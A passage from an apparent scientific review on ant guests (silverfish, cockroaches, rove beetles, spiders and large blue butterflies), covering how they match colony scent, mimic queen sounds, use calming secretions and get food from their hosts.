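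*Lepisma saccharinum* usually lives in houses in temperate Europe. One population has lived in wood ant nests in Belgium for at least three years and still has its own scent, so a guest does not pick up the colony's scent merely by living in the nest.

### Telling making from taking

Researchers can test whether a guest makes its scent or takes it from the ants by keeping the guest away from ants and seeing whether the scent fades, as it should if it came from them. They can also put a labelled compound on the ants and check whether it reaches the guest, or move the guest to a colony that smells different and see whether the guest's scent changes.

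None of these tests is conclusive alone. A guest that loses its scent in isolation might have stopped making it, as *P. rebeli* caterpillars can when they have no host. A label that reaches the guest proves that wax moves between the animals, but the guest could still make some of its own. A guest that takes on a new colony's scent after a transfer might itself have made the ant species' general scent and taken only the details specific to that colony from the ants.

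Von Beeren and colleagues used both isolation and a chemical label to study *Malayatelura ponerophila*, a silverfish that steals food from the Southeast Asian army ant *Leptogenys distinguenda* and often rubs itself against the workers. The label was a hydrocarbon containing deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which distinguished it from natural wax. They coated 60 newly emerged workers with it and kept them for three days with 100 older workers, 21 silverfish and 10 woodlice.

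At the end, the silverfish had a median of 44.6 nanograms of the label per square millimetre of body surface, almost as much as the coated workers still carried (46.2) and about four times as much as the older workers (10.6). The woodlice had almost none. They could have absorbed it, because other woodlice that the researchers coated directly held plenty. The silverfish must therefore have got the label through close contact with the ants and not just from being in the same box.

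In a second experiment, the researchers kept silverfish away from their hosts for six or nine days. The median amount of hydrocarbon fell from 55 nanograms per square millimetre to 11 after six days and 14 after nine. They then put other silverfish, some isolated and some not, into nests with 200 workers from raiding parties and watched up to 50 encounters for each.

The ants were more aggressive towards silverfish that had been isolated from ants. They seized 4% of the 53 silverfish that had stayed with ants, 26% of the 38 isolated for six days and 20% of the 15 isolated for nine. Most of the six-day seizures happened in one colony, where the ants seized all eight isolated silverfish, so these percentages are only a rough guide. The rise in aggression is more reliable because it occurred in every colony.

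Isolation might have weakened the silverfish or given them a strange smell from the box. To check this, von Beeren and colleagues let some of them spend 24 hours with newly emerged workers after six days alone. The scent of these silverfish became more like their hosts' again, and the ants were less aggressive towards them than towards silverfish without renewed contact. The researchers also isolated ant workers for nine days. The workers did not lose their hydrocarbons, and their nestmates were aggressive in only 5 of 2,777 interactions.

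So *M. ponerophila* almost certainly takes its scent from the ants. It usually stays in the middle of the nest among newly emerged workers, which are easier to rub against because they move less and are less aggressive than older ants. A silverfish that goes too long without contact loses scent, and the ants become more likely to attack it when it approaches them for more.

Other silverfish seem to make their scent themselves. Silverfish keep moulting as adults and shed the hydrocarbons with their old skin. Parmentier and colleagues kept some individuals away from ants until they had moulted. Two *Tricholepisma aureum*, a species that specialises in *Messor* ants, still resembled their hosts chemically afterwards, with a dissimilarity of 0.23 compared with 0.32 for those living among the ants.

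*Neoasterolepisma curtiseta*, which lives with many kinds of ants, did the opposite. The dissimilarity between its scent and that of its *Camponotus* hosts was 0.52 when it lived with them and 0.90 after a moult without them. After moulting, individuals from *Camponotus* nests smelled much like those from *Formica* nests. *T. aureum* and *N. curtiseta* belong to the same subfamily, so even fairly close relatives can differ in strategy.

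These results come from only two moulted silverfish per species and host. The specialists may also have got their scent back by eating or rubbing against their old skins. Parmentier and colleagues think this is unlikely because the silverfish had about as much hydrocarbon as before, and some should have been lost in the transfer. They expect the specialists to pick up the colony's particular blend by contact as well, so the final scent would be partly made by the silverfish and partly acquired from the colony.

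### Cockroaches that smell of one colony

Cockroaches of the genus *Attaphila*, which are about three millimetres long, live with leafcutter ants and appear to eat the fungus the ants grow. Some reach new colonies by following the ants' trails, and others cling to young queens leaving to mate. Nehring and colleagues collected them in Panama from colonies of two ant species, *Atta colombica* and *Acromyrmex octospinosus*, and found that each ant species had its own *Attaphila* species.

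The researchers put 70 cockroaches, one at a time, into small dishes with some fungus and a few workers. The workers came from the cockroach's own colony, from another colony of the same ant species or from the other ant species. For the first five minutes, an observer who did not know where the cockroach came from recorded how the ants treated it. Workers from its own colony were hardly ever aggressive, those from another colony of the same species were more aggressive, and those of the other species attacked most. The researchers then checked how many cockroaches were still alive after 48 hours:

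| Workers in the dish | Cockroaches alive after 48 hours |
| --- | --- |
| Own colony | 17 of 22 |
| Another colony, same species | 9 of 23 |
| Other ant species | 10 of 25 |

The dishes probably caused some of the deaths, since they had few hiding places and may have been too dry. A statistical model based on all the trials predicted that 34% of the cockroaches would die without any aggression and 74% would die if every encounter was aggressive, so attacks still seem to account for much of the difference.

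The cockroaches also smelled like their hosts. Nehring and colleagues tested whether a statistical method could assign ants and cockroaches to the right colony from their scent alone. It got 34 of 39 animals from *Atta* nests right, including 18 of the 20 cockroaches. It got 22 of 27 animals from *Acromyrmex* nests right, including all 15 ants but only 7 of the 12 cockroaches. Random groupings typically got 48% of the *Acromyrmex* sample right. The chemical evidence for a colony-specific scent is therefore strong for the *Atta* cockroaches and rather weak for the *Acromyrmex* cockroaches, although the ants' behaviour suggests that both have one.

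It isn't clear whether the cockroaches make this scent themselves or take it from the ants. To find out, Nehring and colleagues suggest isolating them or raising them for a while in nests of the other ant species. If a cockroach from an *Atta* nest came to smell like *Acromyrmex* after being moved, it would have to be taking most of its scent from the ants, but if it kept the *Atta* scent, it would probably be making it.

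Cockroaches from *Acromyrmex* nests met less aggression from both kinds of ants, and they tended to have less scent. Nehring and colleagues explain this with a model in which ants respond to what is added to their own scent and largely ignore what is missing. An ant smells its own colony all the time, so its sense organs may stop responding to those compounds when they are at their usual strength. It would still notice a foreign compound or an unusually large amount of a familiar one.

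On this model, a guest with little scent gives an ant little to react to, even if the proportions are wrong. The cockroaches fit the model but are weak evidence for it. The difference in the amount of scent between the two species narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067), and the species may differ in other ways that matter to ants. A better test would change the amount of scent on cockroaches of one species.

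### Resemblance without proof of deception

Rove beetles that live with army ants show how hard it is to infer from a close scent match that the host is deceived. *Chemical and behavioral integration of army ant-associated rove beetles* (2018) compared two groups of beetles from a Costa Rican colony of *Eciton burchellii*. The specialists were 46 ant-shaped beetles of three species, each found with only one host. The generalists were 14 *Tetradonia*, the quick beetles that hide in crevices and live with several army ants. The researchers also tested 10 workers of another army ant, *Eciton hamatum*.

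They put each animal into a box with about 100 *E. burchellii* workers and watched it for one minute:

| | Specialist beetles | *Tetradonia* | Foreign ants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average contacts with workers | 37 | 3.5 | 23 |
| Average attacks by workers | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The specialists sought out the ants, and ants and specialists often groomed each other. The specialists' scent was so close to that of the colony's larvae and small and medium-sized workers that a statistical method could not separate them. *Tetradonia* had the same compounds as the ants, but in proportions that matched less closely, and had less hydrocarbon overall.

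So the beetles with the closer match were also better integrated, as one would expect if the scent deceives the ants. The foreign ants fit this pattern less well. Based on the average blends in the study, the dissimilarity between the foreign ants and the host's medium-sized workers is about 0.17, compared with about 0.29 and 0.38 for the two species of *Tetradonia* beetle. Yet the workers attacked the foreign ants, whose overall scent was closer to their own, and left the beetles alone.

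*Tetradonia* had fewer contacts, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. The foreign ants received about one attack for every four contacts. At that rate, the 14 *Tetradonia* would have received about 13 attacks in total. Having less scent may have helped the beetles. The ants may also recognise strangers by a few particular compounds, or one minute may have been too short, since ants regularly attacked *Tetradonia* in the later tests by the same group.

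The 2018 study sets two conditions for calling a resemblance mimicry. The ants have to notice the guest and treat it as something of interest, and the guest has to benefit because the resemblance deceives them. Grooming satisfies the first condition for the specialists. Testing the second would require changing the beetles' scent and seeing whether the ants' behaviour changed. The researchers did not do this experiment, though they think it likely that the ants mistake the specialists for nestmates. Isolating the beetles would not work, because the specialists die within a few days without ants.

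Guests can also come to smell like ants in other ways. *Tetradonia* beetles prey on army ants and could pick up hydrocarbons while handling and eating them. The specialists touch the ants constantly, so their scent could be partly a result of being accepted. The ants may also have less reason to attack some guests. *Social integration of macroparasites in ant societies* (Von Beeren, 2011) found that *Leptogenys* ants were more aggressive towards beetles that ate their brood than towards beetles that did not.

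A spider that lives with the same army ant as *M. ponerophila* shows why it helps to change a guest's scent as well as measure it. Hashim, Witte and von Beeren (2012), in *The social integration of a myrmecophilous spider*, gave *Gamasomorpha maschwitzi* both the label test and the isolation test. Like the silverfish, it took up the label from the ants and lost much of its scent without them. But when the isolated spiders went back, the ants still accepted them, though von Beeren reports that the workers inspected them more. The spider's scent apparently makes some difference, but it cannot be the main reason the ants leave it alone. Chemical analysis alone would have suggested that the spider and the silverfish depended on their scent in the same way.

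### When scent is not enough

Zemeitat, Coquilleau and colleagues (2025), in *Ant responses in a lycaenid–ant symbiosis are not facilitated by cuticular compounds*, tested scent with and without the animal that carries it. They studied the imperial blue, *Jalmenus evagoras*, an Australian butterfly in the same family as the large blues, Lycaenidae. Its caterpillars live on acacia trees, where *Iridomyrmex mayri* ants protect them in return for sugars and amino acids. The caterpillars do not live in the nest, but a newly hatched one has much the same problem as a guest that does. Its mother may have laid her eggs among ants from a different colony than the one that tended her, so it may not hatch with the right colony scent.

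In the first experiment, the researchers soaked strips of filter paper in extracts from nearly full-grown caterpillars or from ants. Each extract came either from the same tree as the ants being tested or from a tree with a different colony. The researchers put one strip at a time into a dish with eight workers and filmed the workers for eight minutes. The workers bit strips with an unfamiliar scent more often, whether it came from ants or caterpillars. They were most likely to drag a strip when it smelled of caterpillars from their own tree. In the wild, these ants sometimes carry young caterpillars away from danger, so dragging may be protective. The ants could evidently tell familiar from unfamiliar, and caterpillar from ant, by scent alone.

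The second experiment consisted of 52 four-minute trials with live caterpillars, some young and small and others in the second-to-last larval stage. The ants paid more attention to the older caterpillars and bit them more. Whether a caterpillar came from the ants' own tree made little difference, although the ants had strongly preferred familiar scent on paper. Biting differed slightly by tree (p = 0.049), but this difference disappeared in the follow-up comparisons.

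The extracts came from caterpillars in the last larval stage, but the older live caterpillars in the other experiment were one stage younger. Zemeitat and colleagues doubt that this difference explains the result, because the two stages look very similar and both attract many ants. Biting is also hard to interpret. It usually means aggression between ants from different colonies, but it may mean something else when an ant bites a caterpillar. A larger caterpillar also gives ants more to bite.

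The most plausible explanation is that a live caterpillar gives the ants other information that outweighs an unfamiliar scent. Older caterpillars produce vibrations and give the ants substantial food. The youngest do neither, but the ants may accept them because they have a general caterpillar smell that is the same in every colony. Zemeitat and colleagues also suggest that the caterpillars' colony scent could result from the ants' attention, since ants that keep touching a caterpillar leave some of their own scent on it.

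## Sounds, touch and calming secretions

A matching scent can explain why ants leave a guest alone, but not why they would feed, carry or guard it. Every nestmate has the colony's scent, yet workers give most of this care to larvae, pupae and queens. The silverfish *Malayatelura ponerophila* matches its hosts' scent closely but still has to steal its food, whereas the large blue caterpillar *P. rebeli* arrives with only a rough match, and workers feed it for up to 23 months.

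To get care, a guest must also signal that it is a larva, a pupa or a queen. Part of that signal may also be chemical, since larvae and queens have their own scents. But ants also respond to sounds, touch and secretions, and some guests use all three.

### Queen sounds from a butterfly

Many ants stridulate, or make sounds by rubbing two parts of the body together. A finely ridged plate lies at the front of the gaster, the bulbous rear part of the ant, and a small spike projects over it from the waist. When the ant raises and lowers her gaster, the spike scrapes along the ridges and produces a series of chirps. According to *Acoustical mimicry in a predatory social parasite* (2009), ants in four subfamilies can do this, and some others drum on the ground. Workers stridulate when a cave-in traps them, for instance, and leafcutters do it most when they find the best leaves. Many biologists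 think that ants only feel the vibrations in the ground, but some evidence suggests that they also hear sounds in the air over a few centimetres.

Large blue caterpillars and pupae make sounds too. The pupa scrapes a tooth against a comb on its abdomen, while the soft caterpillar probably contracts its muscles to squeeze air through its breathing tubes. *Myrmica* larvae are silent, so if the caterpillar's sounds imitate anything, they must imitate an adult ant, even though the caterpillar smells like a larva.

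Barbero, Thomas and colleagues (2009), in *Queen Ants Make Distinctive Sounds that Are Mimicked by a Butterfly Social Parasite*, found that the adult ant whose sounds the butterfly mimics is probably the queen. They recorded *P. rebeli* caterpillars and pupae, and workers and queens of its host *Myrmica schencki*, while the animals were calm. Earlier recordings had come from distressed animals. They then played the new recordings through a speaker to groups of workers in the laboratory.

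Both worker and queen sounds drew the ants to the speaker, and they touched it with their antennae. The workers also stood on guard far more often when they heard queen sounds than when they heard worker sounds, in the posture that *Myrmica* workers adopt beside something valuable to the colony. They stood on guard as often for pupal sounds as for queen sounds. They did so slightly less often for caterpillar sounds, but the difference was not statistically significant.

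The butterfly's sounds can prompt workers to guard a speaker that has neither the right scent nor the right shape, but this doesn't show that sound gets caterpillars fed. The evidence that sound brings better care inside the nest is indirect. When something disturbs a nest, workers rescue *P. rebeli* caterpillars before their own larvae, and Barbero's group argues that neither scent nor begging accounts for this preference.

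The resemblance to queens is also looser than the word "mimicry" suggests. *Acoustical mimicry*, by the same group, gives these averages:

| | Pulse length (milliseconds) | Pulses per second | Main frequency (hertz) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *M. schencki* workers | 21 | 39 | 1,132 |
| *M. schencki* queens | 21 | 35 | 812 |
| *P. rebeli* pupae | 40 | 13 | 531 |
| *P. rebeli* caterpillars | 36 | 13 | 404 |

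The butterfly's pulses are longer, slower and lower in pitch than those of queen or worker ants. They are closer to the queens' pulses mainly because those are lower and slightly slower than the workers'. The workers evidently don't need a close match.

The behavior of *M. schencki* queens suggests that the ants mistake *P. rebeli* pupae for queens. Workers tend the pupae gently, but the queens attack them, as they might attack a rival. The evidence would be stronger if the queens also attacked a speaker playing pupal sounds, because something other than sound could provoke them to attack a live pupa.

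Queens of all three *Myrmica* species that the group recorded sounded alike. An ant therefore can't tell from sound which species or colony another animal belongs to, and sound doesn't save a caterpillar in the wrong nest. Caterpillars of another large blue, *P. arion*, die more than five times as often with *M. scabrinodis* as with their proper host, *M. sabuleti*, although the queens of both ants make the same sounds. The group concludes that scent gets a caterpillar accepted and that sound then raises its rank.

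*P. arion* complicates the second half of that conclusion. Its caterpillars live in the outer chambers and eat the ants' brood, so the researchers expected them to be poorer mimics than *P. rebeli*, which lives among the nurses. Instead, the pupae and the caterpillars that had not yet met ants matched the queens' sounds more closely than *P. rebeli* did. Only the caterpillars already living with ants matched them less closely. The *P. arion* sample was only ten animals, but it gives no sign that a closer match in sound goes with better care.

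*Variation in Butterfly Larval Acoustics* (Sala, Casacci and colleagues, 2014) reports that workers' responses to recorded caterpillar sounds depended on when the caterpillars were recorded. Workers responded most to recordings made after adoption for a species that the ants feed, and to recordings made before any contact with ants for a species that eats brood. A predatory caterpillar may therefore use sound mainly to get into the nest, while one that the ants feed may use it mainly to get care once inside.

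### The rhythm study of 2026

These comparisons used pitch, pulse length and pulse rate. In *Rhythmic signaling of ants and butterflies with varying degrees of myrmecophily*, De Gregorio, Sondej and colleagues (2026) looked at rhythm instead. They analysed 56 recordings, one per animal, of two kinds of ants (*Myrmica* and *Tetramorium*) and the caterpillars of nine butterfly species. The butterflies ranged from two copper species that don't associate with ants to the Alcon blue, which can't survive without them.

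The researchers marked the start of every pulse and measured the time from each start to the next. They then compared neighbouring intervals:

r = t₁ / (t₁ + t₂)

t₁ is one interval and t₂ is the interval after it. If the two are equal, as in the ticking of a metronome, r is 0.5. If the second is twice as long as the first, r is 1/3, and if the first is twice as long as the second, r is 2/3. The researchers call a rhythm with many of these 1:2 and 2:1 ratios "double meter". To check that a ratio was common, they compared the number of values in a range around it with the number just below and just above that range. For the regular beat, the range was 0.444 to 0.555.

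All the groups, including the coppers, kept a regular beat, so the beat is unlikely to be an imitation of ants. The ants were also less regular than every group of caterpillars. Apart from the ants, only the group most dependent on them, the Alcon blue and the silver-studded blue (*Plebejus argus*), used double meter.

The correlation is interesting, but it depends on eight recordings of two species, and most of the measurements came from the Alcon blue. The species also differ in other ways. The two coppers belong to a different subfamily from the other seven butterflies, and De Gregorio and colleagues suggest that the surface a caterpillar lives on could affect its rhythm.

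The researchers did not play any of the rhythms to ants, so the study doesn't show that rhythm affects how ants behave. But in a University of Warwick press release, De Gregorio said of the caterpillars, "By matching the ants' beat, they can convince them they belong." The subheading of Science News' *Keeping a beat wins caterpillars friends in low places* says that the mimicry gets workers to protect or even feed the caterpillar. Both claims may be right. Researchers could test them by playing workers an Alcon blue recording with the long and short gaps evened out, and seeing whether they respond less than they do to the original.

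### A parasite that ants save first

An ant that parasitises other ants already has the organs to make ant sounds. *Myrmica karavajevi* is a rare, workerless inquiline that lives with *M. scabrinodis*. *The Inquiline Ant Myrmica karavajevi Uses Both Chemical and Vibroacoustic Deception Mechanisms* (Casacci, Barbero and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of its scent, its sounds and how its hosts treated its pupae, using colonies from Kraków, Poland.

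Parasite queens and host queens had the same 45 hydrocarbons. A statistical method that sorted the ants by scent misclassified parasite queens as host queens 27% of the time and host queens as parasite queens 8% of the time. It hardly ever misclassified host workers. These figures suggest a strong resemblance between the queens with some differences left, although the abstract describes the parasites as having "perfectly imitated" host queens.

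The parasites smelled no more like the queens of their own colony than like those of other colonies. This fits with the parasites making a general host-queen scent themselves, but Casacci and colleagues had too few animals to isolate some from their hosts and check. As with other inquilines, much of the likeness may also come from shared ancestry.

The sounds gave a similar result. The researchers recorded five parasite queens, five host queens and seven host workers. The parasites' sounds differed measurably from those of both kinds of host but were closer to the host queens'. For the playback test, the researchers put ten workers at a time in a small box with a speaker under a thin layer of soil. Each group heard a host queen, a host worker, a parasite queen or white noise. They tested 360 workers in all.

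The workers walked over the speaker, rested on it and touched it with their antennae more when it played any ant sound than when it played noise. They did this most for the sounds of the two kinds of queen, with no significant difference between host and parasite. The ants therefore either missed the differences the researchers had measured or didn't treat them as important.

In the rescue test, the researchers put nine host workers in a chamber with three pupae of host workers, three of host queens and three of parasite queens. After ten minutes in the dark, they shone a 60-watt lamp on the chamber from ten centimetres away. The workers carried the pupae into a dark chamber next door. The researchers ran the test nine times, with 81 pupae in total.

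Workers tended to rescue the parasite pupae first, ahead of their own queen pupae (p = 0.018), and the worker pupae last. The time until rescue, however, did not differ significantly between parasite and host queen pupae (p = 0.198). Workers clearly valued the parasites at least as highly as their own future queens, but the evidence that they valued them more is weaker.

Size may also explain the result. An adult parasite queen has only about half the surface area of a host queen, so parasite queen pupae are presumably smaller too and may be easier to pick up. The worker pupae were also older and had already hardened, whereas all the queen pupae were still white. The researchers analysed the scent and sound of adults, so those results can't explain why the workers saved the pupae. Repeating the experiment with pupae of matched size and age, some of them washed in solvent to remove their scent,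 would help separate the effects of size, age and scent.

*The Pied Piper* (2015) describes a parasitic beetle whose sounds, like those of some butterflies, change how ants behave. But the best-studied beetle guests seem to rely mainly on secretions.

### Secretions that calm and secretions that attract

Bert Hölldobler began working on these beetles in the 1960s. He mainly studied *Lomechusoides strumosus*, the rove beetle that gets ants to carry it into their nests, and its relative *Lomechusa pubicollis*. Older papers call the first one *Lomechusa strumosa* and the second *Atemeles pubicollis*. In *Communication between Ants and Their Guests* (1971), Hölldobler wrote that ants accept guests because the guests use the same chemical and mechanical signals as their hosts.

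*Formica* ants treat the larvae like their own brood and lick substances off their skin. Hölldobler (1967), in *Zur Physiologie der Gast-Wirt-Beziehungen (Myrmecophilie) bei Ameisen*, extracted these substances with acetone and soaked dummies in the extract. The ants then treated the dummies like brood too. Dummies don't move or beg, so the secretion alone was enough to get brood care, though the larvae's begging presumably adds to the effect.

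An adult *L. strumosus* responds in two stages to ants that may attack it. When an ant approaches, the beetle stretches its legs outwards. The ant usually licks them first, especially the thick upper part, which is full of gland cells. The beetle then curls up the tip of its abdomen, which contains the appeasement glands, and offers it to the ant while reaching back to touch the ant with its antennae. Even ants that were aggressive at first often start to lick the tip, where a whitish droplet may appear, and their aggression fades.

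This can take 5 to 20 minutes. The beetle uncurls only after this, letting the ant reach the golden tufts of hair along the sides of its abdomen, where the adoption glands open. The ant seizes a tuft and lifts the beetle, which folds its legs and antennae against its body like a pupa. The ant then carries it to the brood chamber.

Hölldobler and colleagues checked the order of events by putting newly collected beetles with ten unfamiliar workers and counting contacts for 15 minutes. The ants touched the abdominal tip most and the legs second most. The beetle also has a gland that releases repellent quinones, and earlier authors thought it was using this gland when it curled its abdomen. Hölldobler and colleagues noticed the repellent's strong smell when beetles met other ant species, but hardly ever when beetles met their host ants.

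The beetle needs this routine several times as an adult, because it changes colonies to find mates and lay its eggs, and each time it meets ants that don't know it.

A comparison with other rove beetles suggests that appeasement glands and adoption glands do different jobs. Beetles of the genus *Pella* have appeasement glands but no adoption glands. They stay out of the inner nest and live mostly on dead or injured ants. *Behavior and exocrine glands in the myrmecophilous beetle Dinarda dentata* (Hölldobler and Kwapich, 2019) examines a beetle with the same host as *L. strumosus*. *D. dentata* can also calm aggressive ants, but it lives mainly in the outer chambers. So appeasement seems to get a beetle tolerated, while adoption gets it into the brood chamber. This is only a reasonable guess, because there are few related species to compare.

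### Imitation or exaggeration

Guests may get care because ants mistake them for brood or queens. Or they may exaggerate a signal ants normally respond to, so that the ants prefer the guests to the real thing. Biologists call such an exaggerated signal a supernormal stimulus, like the oversized model egg that a bird prefers to sit on. The two explanations overlap, because a guest has to imitate a signal before it can exaggerate it. Hölldobler and colleagues combine them when they call the adoption secretion a "supernormal imitation" of the signal for brood care.

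If guests merely imitate the model, ants should treat them about as well as they treat the model, and worse as the resemblance declines. If guests exaggerate, ants should treat them better than the model, at least up to a point.

The playback results favour imitation over a supernormal stimulus. Workers responded to the sounds of *P. rebeli* pupae and *M. karavajevi* queens about as strongly as to those of real queens, but no more strongly. A queen's sounds are lower and slower than a worker's, and those of *P. rebeli* pupae are lower and slower still. If that exaggeration made them a supernormal stimulus, workers should have guarded the speaker more when it played pupa sounds than when it played queen sounds.

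Exaggeration has more support in the beetles. Their larvae beg more intensely than ant larvae and get more food from the workers. But the begging, rather than the secretion, could explain the extra food, and nobody has identified the substances in the beetles' appeasement and adoption glands. Erich Wasmann thought instead that the ants became addicted to the secretion. A taste for it could explain the licking, but it is less obvious why that would make ants treat a soaked dummy as brood.

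Sealing a beetle's adoption glands can show whether it needs them, but not which explanation is right, because the ants would stop adopting it under either one. A better test would let ants choose between dummies with extract from beetle larvae and dummies with extract from ant larvae, in several doses. If the ants preferred beetle extract even at the dose found on a real ant larva, that would be good evidence for exaggeration. If they preferred more of either extract, the beetles might only be producing more of an ordinary brood signal, which would still be an exaggeration, but only in quantity.

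The equivalent test for sound would use computer-altered recordings, which *Acoustical mimicry* already proposes using to find out how much variation ants accept. The recordings would lower the pitch in steps from a worker's to a queen's, and then well below. If the outsiders' sounds work by imitating the queen's, guarding should peak near her pitch, but if they work by exaggerating hers, guarding should keep increasing for a while as the pitch drops below it. Repeating the test with the pulse rate would show which feature the workers respond to.

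## Getting fed, and what it costs the colony

Guests that imitate brood or queens can get workers to feed them, but many guests eat without any care from the ants. They scavenge what the colony drops or throws out, steal food from workers, beg workers to regurgitate it, or eat the brood. One species may do several of these, and how much the colony loses depends a good deal on the mix.

### Scavenging and robbing

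A scavenger harms the colony least. The case-bearing *Clytra* larva, for example, feeds on the wood ants' refuse.

The rove beetle *Homoeusa acuminata* climbs onto prey that ants are carrying and eats it on the way. *Taxonomy of Homoeusa Kraatz, 1856 (Coleoptera, Staphylinidae) from the East Palearctic* reports that two related species do the same while the ants ignore them, and that they also eat prey the ants have dropped. Whether stealing or scavenging works better may depend on how busy the trail is.

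Another rove beetle, *Dinarda dentata*, steals food from ants inside the nest. When a returning forager offers a droplet to a nestmate, the beetle slips between them and takes a share. *Behavior and exocrine glands in the myrmecophilous beetle Dinarda dentata* also reports that the beetle sometimes touches a loaded forager's lower lip, which makes her bring up a small droplet. She turns aggressive soon afterwards, and the beetle holds her off with its calming secretion.

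### The highwayman beetle

Begging works because ants share food almost by reflex. A forager carries liquid home in her crop, a stomach that holds food for the colony. A nestmate gets some by tapping her head with its antennae. Dejean, Orivel and colleagues (2016) point out in *A cuckoo-like parasitic moth leads African weaver ant colonies to their ruin* that a guest can get fed with quite a rough version of this tapping.

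The beetle *Amphotis marginata* begs for food on the trails of *Lasius fuliginosus*, a shiny black ant whose foragers carry honeydew home from trees up to 30 metres away. *Amphotis marginata (Coleoptera: Nitidulidae) a highwayman of the ant Lasius fuliginosus* (Hölldobler and Kwapich, 2017) reports that the beetle shelters beside the trail by day, often near the nest or where the trail narrows. After dark it approaches homebound ants with its head raised. An ant may lick its head for a second or two while the beetle drums on hers, but most ants then hurry on. In about one attempt in four or five, the ant stays long enough for the beetle to rub her lower lip with its bristly mouthparts. She then opens her jaws wide and regurgitates, though usually only if her crop is full.

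To measure the food, Hölldobler fed ants honey water containing phosphorus-32, a radioactive isotope. He then washed them and put them in boxes with beetles and unfed nestmates. A day later he measured the radioactivity of each live insect, which indicated how much of the food it held.

On average, a beetle took 24% of an ant's crop contents in one feeding, though the amount varied a lot. Each beetle got 1.8 times as much food from the labelled ants as each unfed nestmate did (p = 0.048). The beetles passed no measurable food to new workers they met. In another test, three beetles lived beside a trail between the ants' food and their nest, and by the fourth day they were 4.8 times as radioactive as on the first.

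The beetle gets food at least as well as a nestmate does, although it doesn't seem to pass for one. Ants often attack it, and it survives by pulling in its legs and antennae and clamping itself to the ground. An ant that flips it over usually bites its legs off. Hölldobler and Kwapich saw no sign that the beetle borrows the colony's scent, but they did not analyse its hydrocarbons. The begging signal isn't specific to one host. Several other ant species also fed the beetles in the laboratory, though less reliably, and one large carpenter ant species often killed them.

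How much this harms a colony is uncertain. A quarter of a load is a lot for one forager to lose, but huge numbers of foragers use these trails day and night. Nobody compared the growth of colonies with and without beetles.

### What acceptance adds

Hölldobler and colleagues describe similar experiments he ran with *Lomechusoides strumosus*, the rove beetle that ants carry into their brood chambers. He put two beetles at a time with ten workers that had drunk the labelled honey water. In 19 groups, the workers came from a nest where the beetles had lived for at least a week, and in the other 13, they came from a foreign colony.

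After 24 hours, the beetles among familiar ants held about as much of the food as the ants did. Those among unfamiliar ants held only 10.4% as much. Both sets of ants had drunk similar amounts, so the unfamiliar ants had about as much to give. Hölldobler and colleagues think the beetle takes on the colony's scent through frequent contact, which would explain the difference. But a beetle among strangers also has to calm them before they feed it, and the tracer can't separate these effects.

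Again, almost all the food passed from the ants to the beetles. After 48 hours with fed beetles, unfed ants had obtained only about 4% of the beetles' average amount, probably by licking droplets from the tips of the beetles' abdomens.

Ants also feed some silverfish. *Co-habiting ants and silverfish display a converging feeding ecology* used coloured food to trace what passed from ants to silverfish. The colour turned up in the guts of 6 of 20 *Atelura formicaria* and 3 of 7 *Proatelurina pseudolepisma*. It found no sign of mouth-to-mouth feeding in *Neoasterolepisma curtiseta* or *N. lusitanum*. The samples are small, but they again suggest that being fed does not depend on a close scent match, since *N. lusitanum* matches its hosts much better than *A. formicaria* does.

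### Large blues that eat brood and large blues that workers feed

Large blue butterflies allow a better comparison of feeding methods, because closely related species use different methods in the nests of the same ant genus. Caterpillars of *Phengaris arion* and *P. teleius* eat the ant brood. Worker ants feed the caterpillars of *P. alcon* and *P. rebeli*, which may also eat a little brood before their first winter.

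A *P. arion* caterpillar weighs about 1.3 milligrams when it enters the nest and grows to an estimated 173 milligrams. It eats the largest ant larvae first. These would soon pupate and no longer be available as food, while the smaller ones keep growing. The caterpillar also stays dormant longer than the ants in spring. It loses 6% of its weight over this period, but the remaining ant larvae gain 27% in total.

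Even so, raising one *P. arion* butterfly takes an estimated 230 of the largest available ant larvae, and therefore a nest with at least 354 *Myrmica sabuleti* workers. At one site, an estimated 85% of the nests were too small to produce a butterfly, and only 5% could produce two or more. Caterpillar deaths in 151 wild nests there broadly confirmed these estimates. Losses were especially high in nests that had taken in more than two caterpillars, apparently because the caterpillars ran out of food in autumn. Caterpillars alone in a nest did better than predicted. Some outlived their host colony's brood, and when the ants deserted the nest, a neighbouring colony moved in with more brood.

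In the laboratory, a *Myrmica* nest can support about six times as many *P. rebeli* caterpillars as *P. arion*, and field data agree. If the yield rises in proportion to the number of workers, the comparison looks roughly like this:

| Workers in the nest | *P. arion* butterflies (eat brood) | *P. rebeli* butterflies (fed by workers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 59 | 0 | 1 |
| 177 | 0 | 3 |
| 354 | 1 | 6 |
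| 708 | 2 | 12 |

Only the minimum of 354 workers and the factor of six come from measurements, and the two butterflies use different host ants. The table still shows why the method matters most in small nests, which were the great majority at that site. *The Pattern of Social Parasitism in Maculinea teleius Butterfly* finds that the size and spacing of host nests also drive parasitism by *P. teleius*, the other brood eater.

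The difference comes from an extra step in the food chain. Ant larvae use part of their food to live and grow, so a caterpillar that eats them gets only some of what the workers fed them. A caterpillar that takes the workers' food directly avoids this loss.

This means less damage to the colony per butterfly, but not necessarily per nest, since one nest can hold several times as many caterpillars. Workers may also put the caterpillars ahead of their own young. Tartally and colleagues note that workers prefer *P. alcon* caterpillars even to the larvae that would become new queens and males.

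Being fed by nurse ants makes the butterfly more dependent on its host. A caterpillar that needs food from nurses has to keep deceiving them for months, while a brood eater can spend more of its time away from them. *Mimetic host shifts in an endangered social parasite of ants* (Thomas, Elmes and colleagues, 2013) found that *P. rebeli* from Spain and Poland use different host ants, and that all the caterpillars died when they had to live with the other population's host. The choice of host matters more when food is short. *Food stress causes differential survival of socially parasitic caterpillars of Maculinea rebeli* (Elmes, Wardlaw and colleagues, 2004) reports that caterpillars already settled in host and non-host colonies survived at different rates under those conditions.

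The link between feeding method and dependence is only a tendency, though. The hoverfly *Microdon mutabilis* spends up to two years eating the brood of the ant *Formica lemani*. Yet *Extreme host specificity by Microdon mutabilis* (Elmes, Barr and colleagues, 1999) describes the fly as extremely localised, although the ant is widespread and abundant. Dependence on one host doesn't always keep a guest rare, either. According to *Taxonomic recovery of the ant cricket Myrmecophilus albicinctus from M. americanus*, collectors have found the cricket *M. americanus* only with the longhorn crazy ant, but it occurs in tropical Asia, northern Africa and the American tropics, presumably because its host does too.

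### Does a guest lose by ruining its colony?

Virulence is the damage a parasite does to its host's survival and reproduction. *Context-dependent coexistence of social parasites* applies the idea to parasites that exploit a colony's food, labour and nest. A very virulent parasite can kill its host so quickly that it limits its own survival and chance to spread. A parasite confined to one colony should therefore do better if it takes less.

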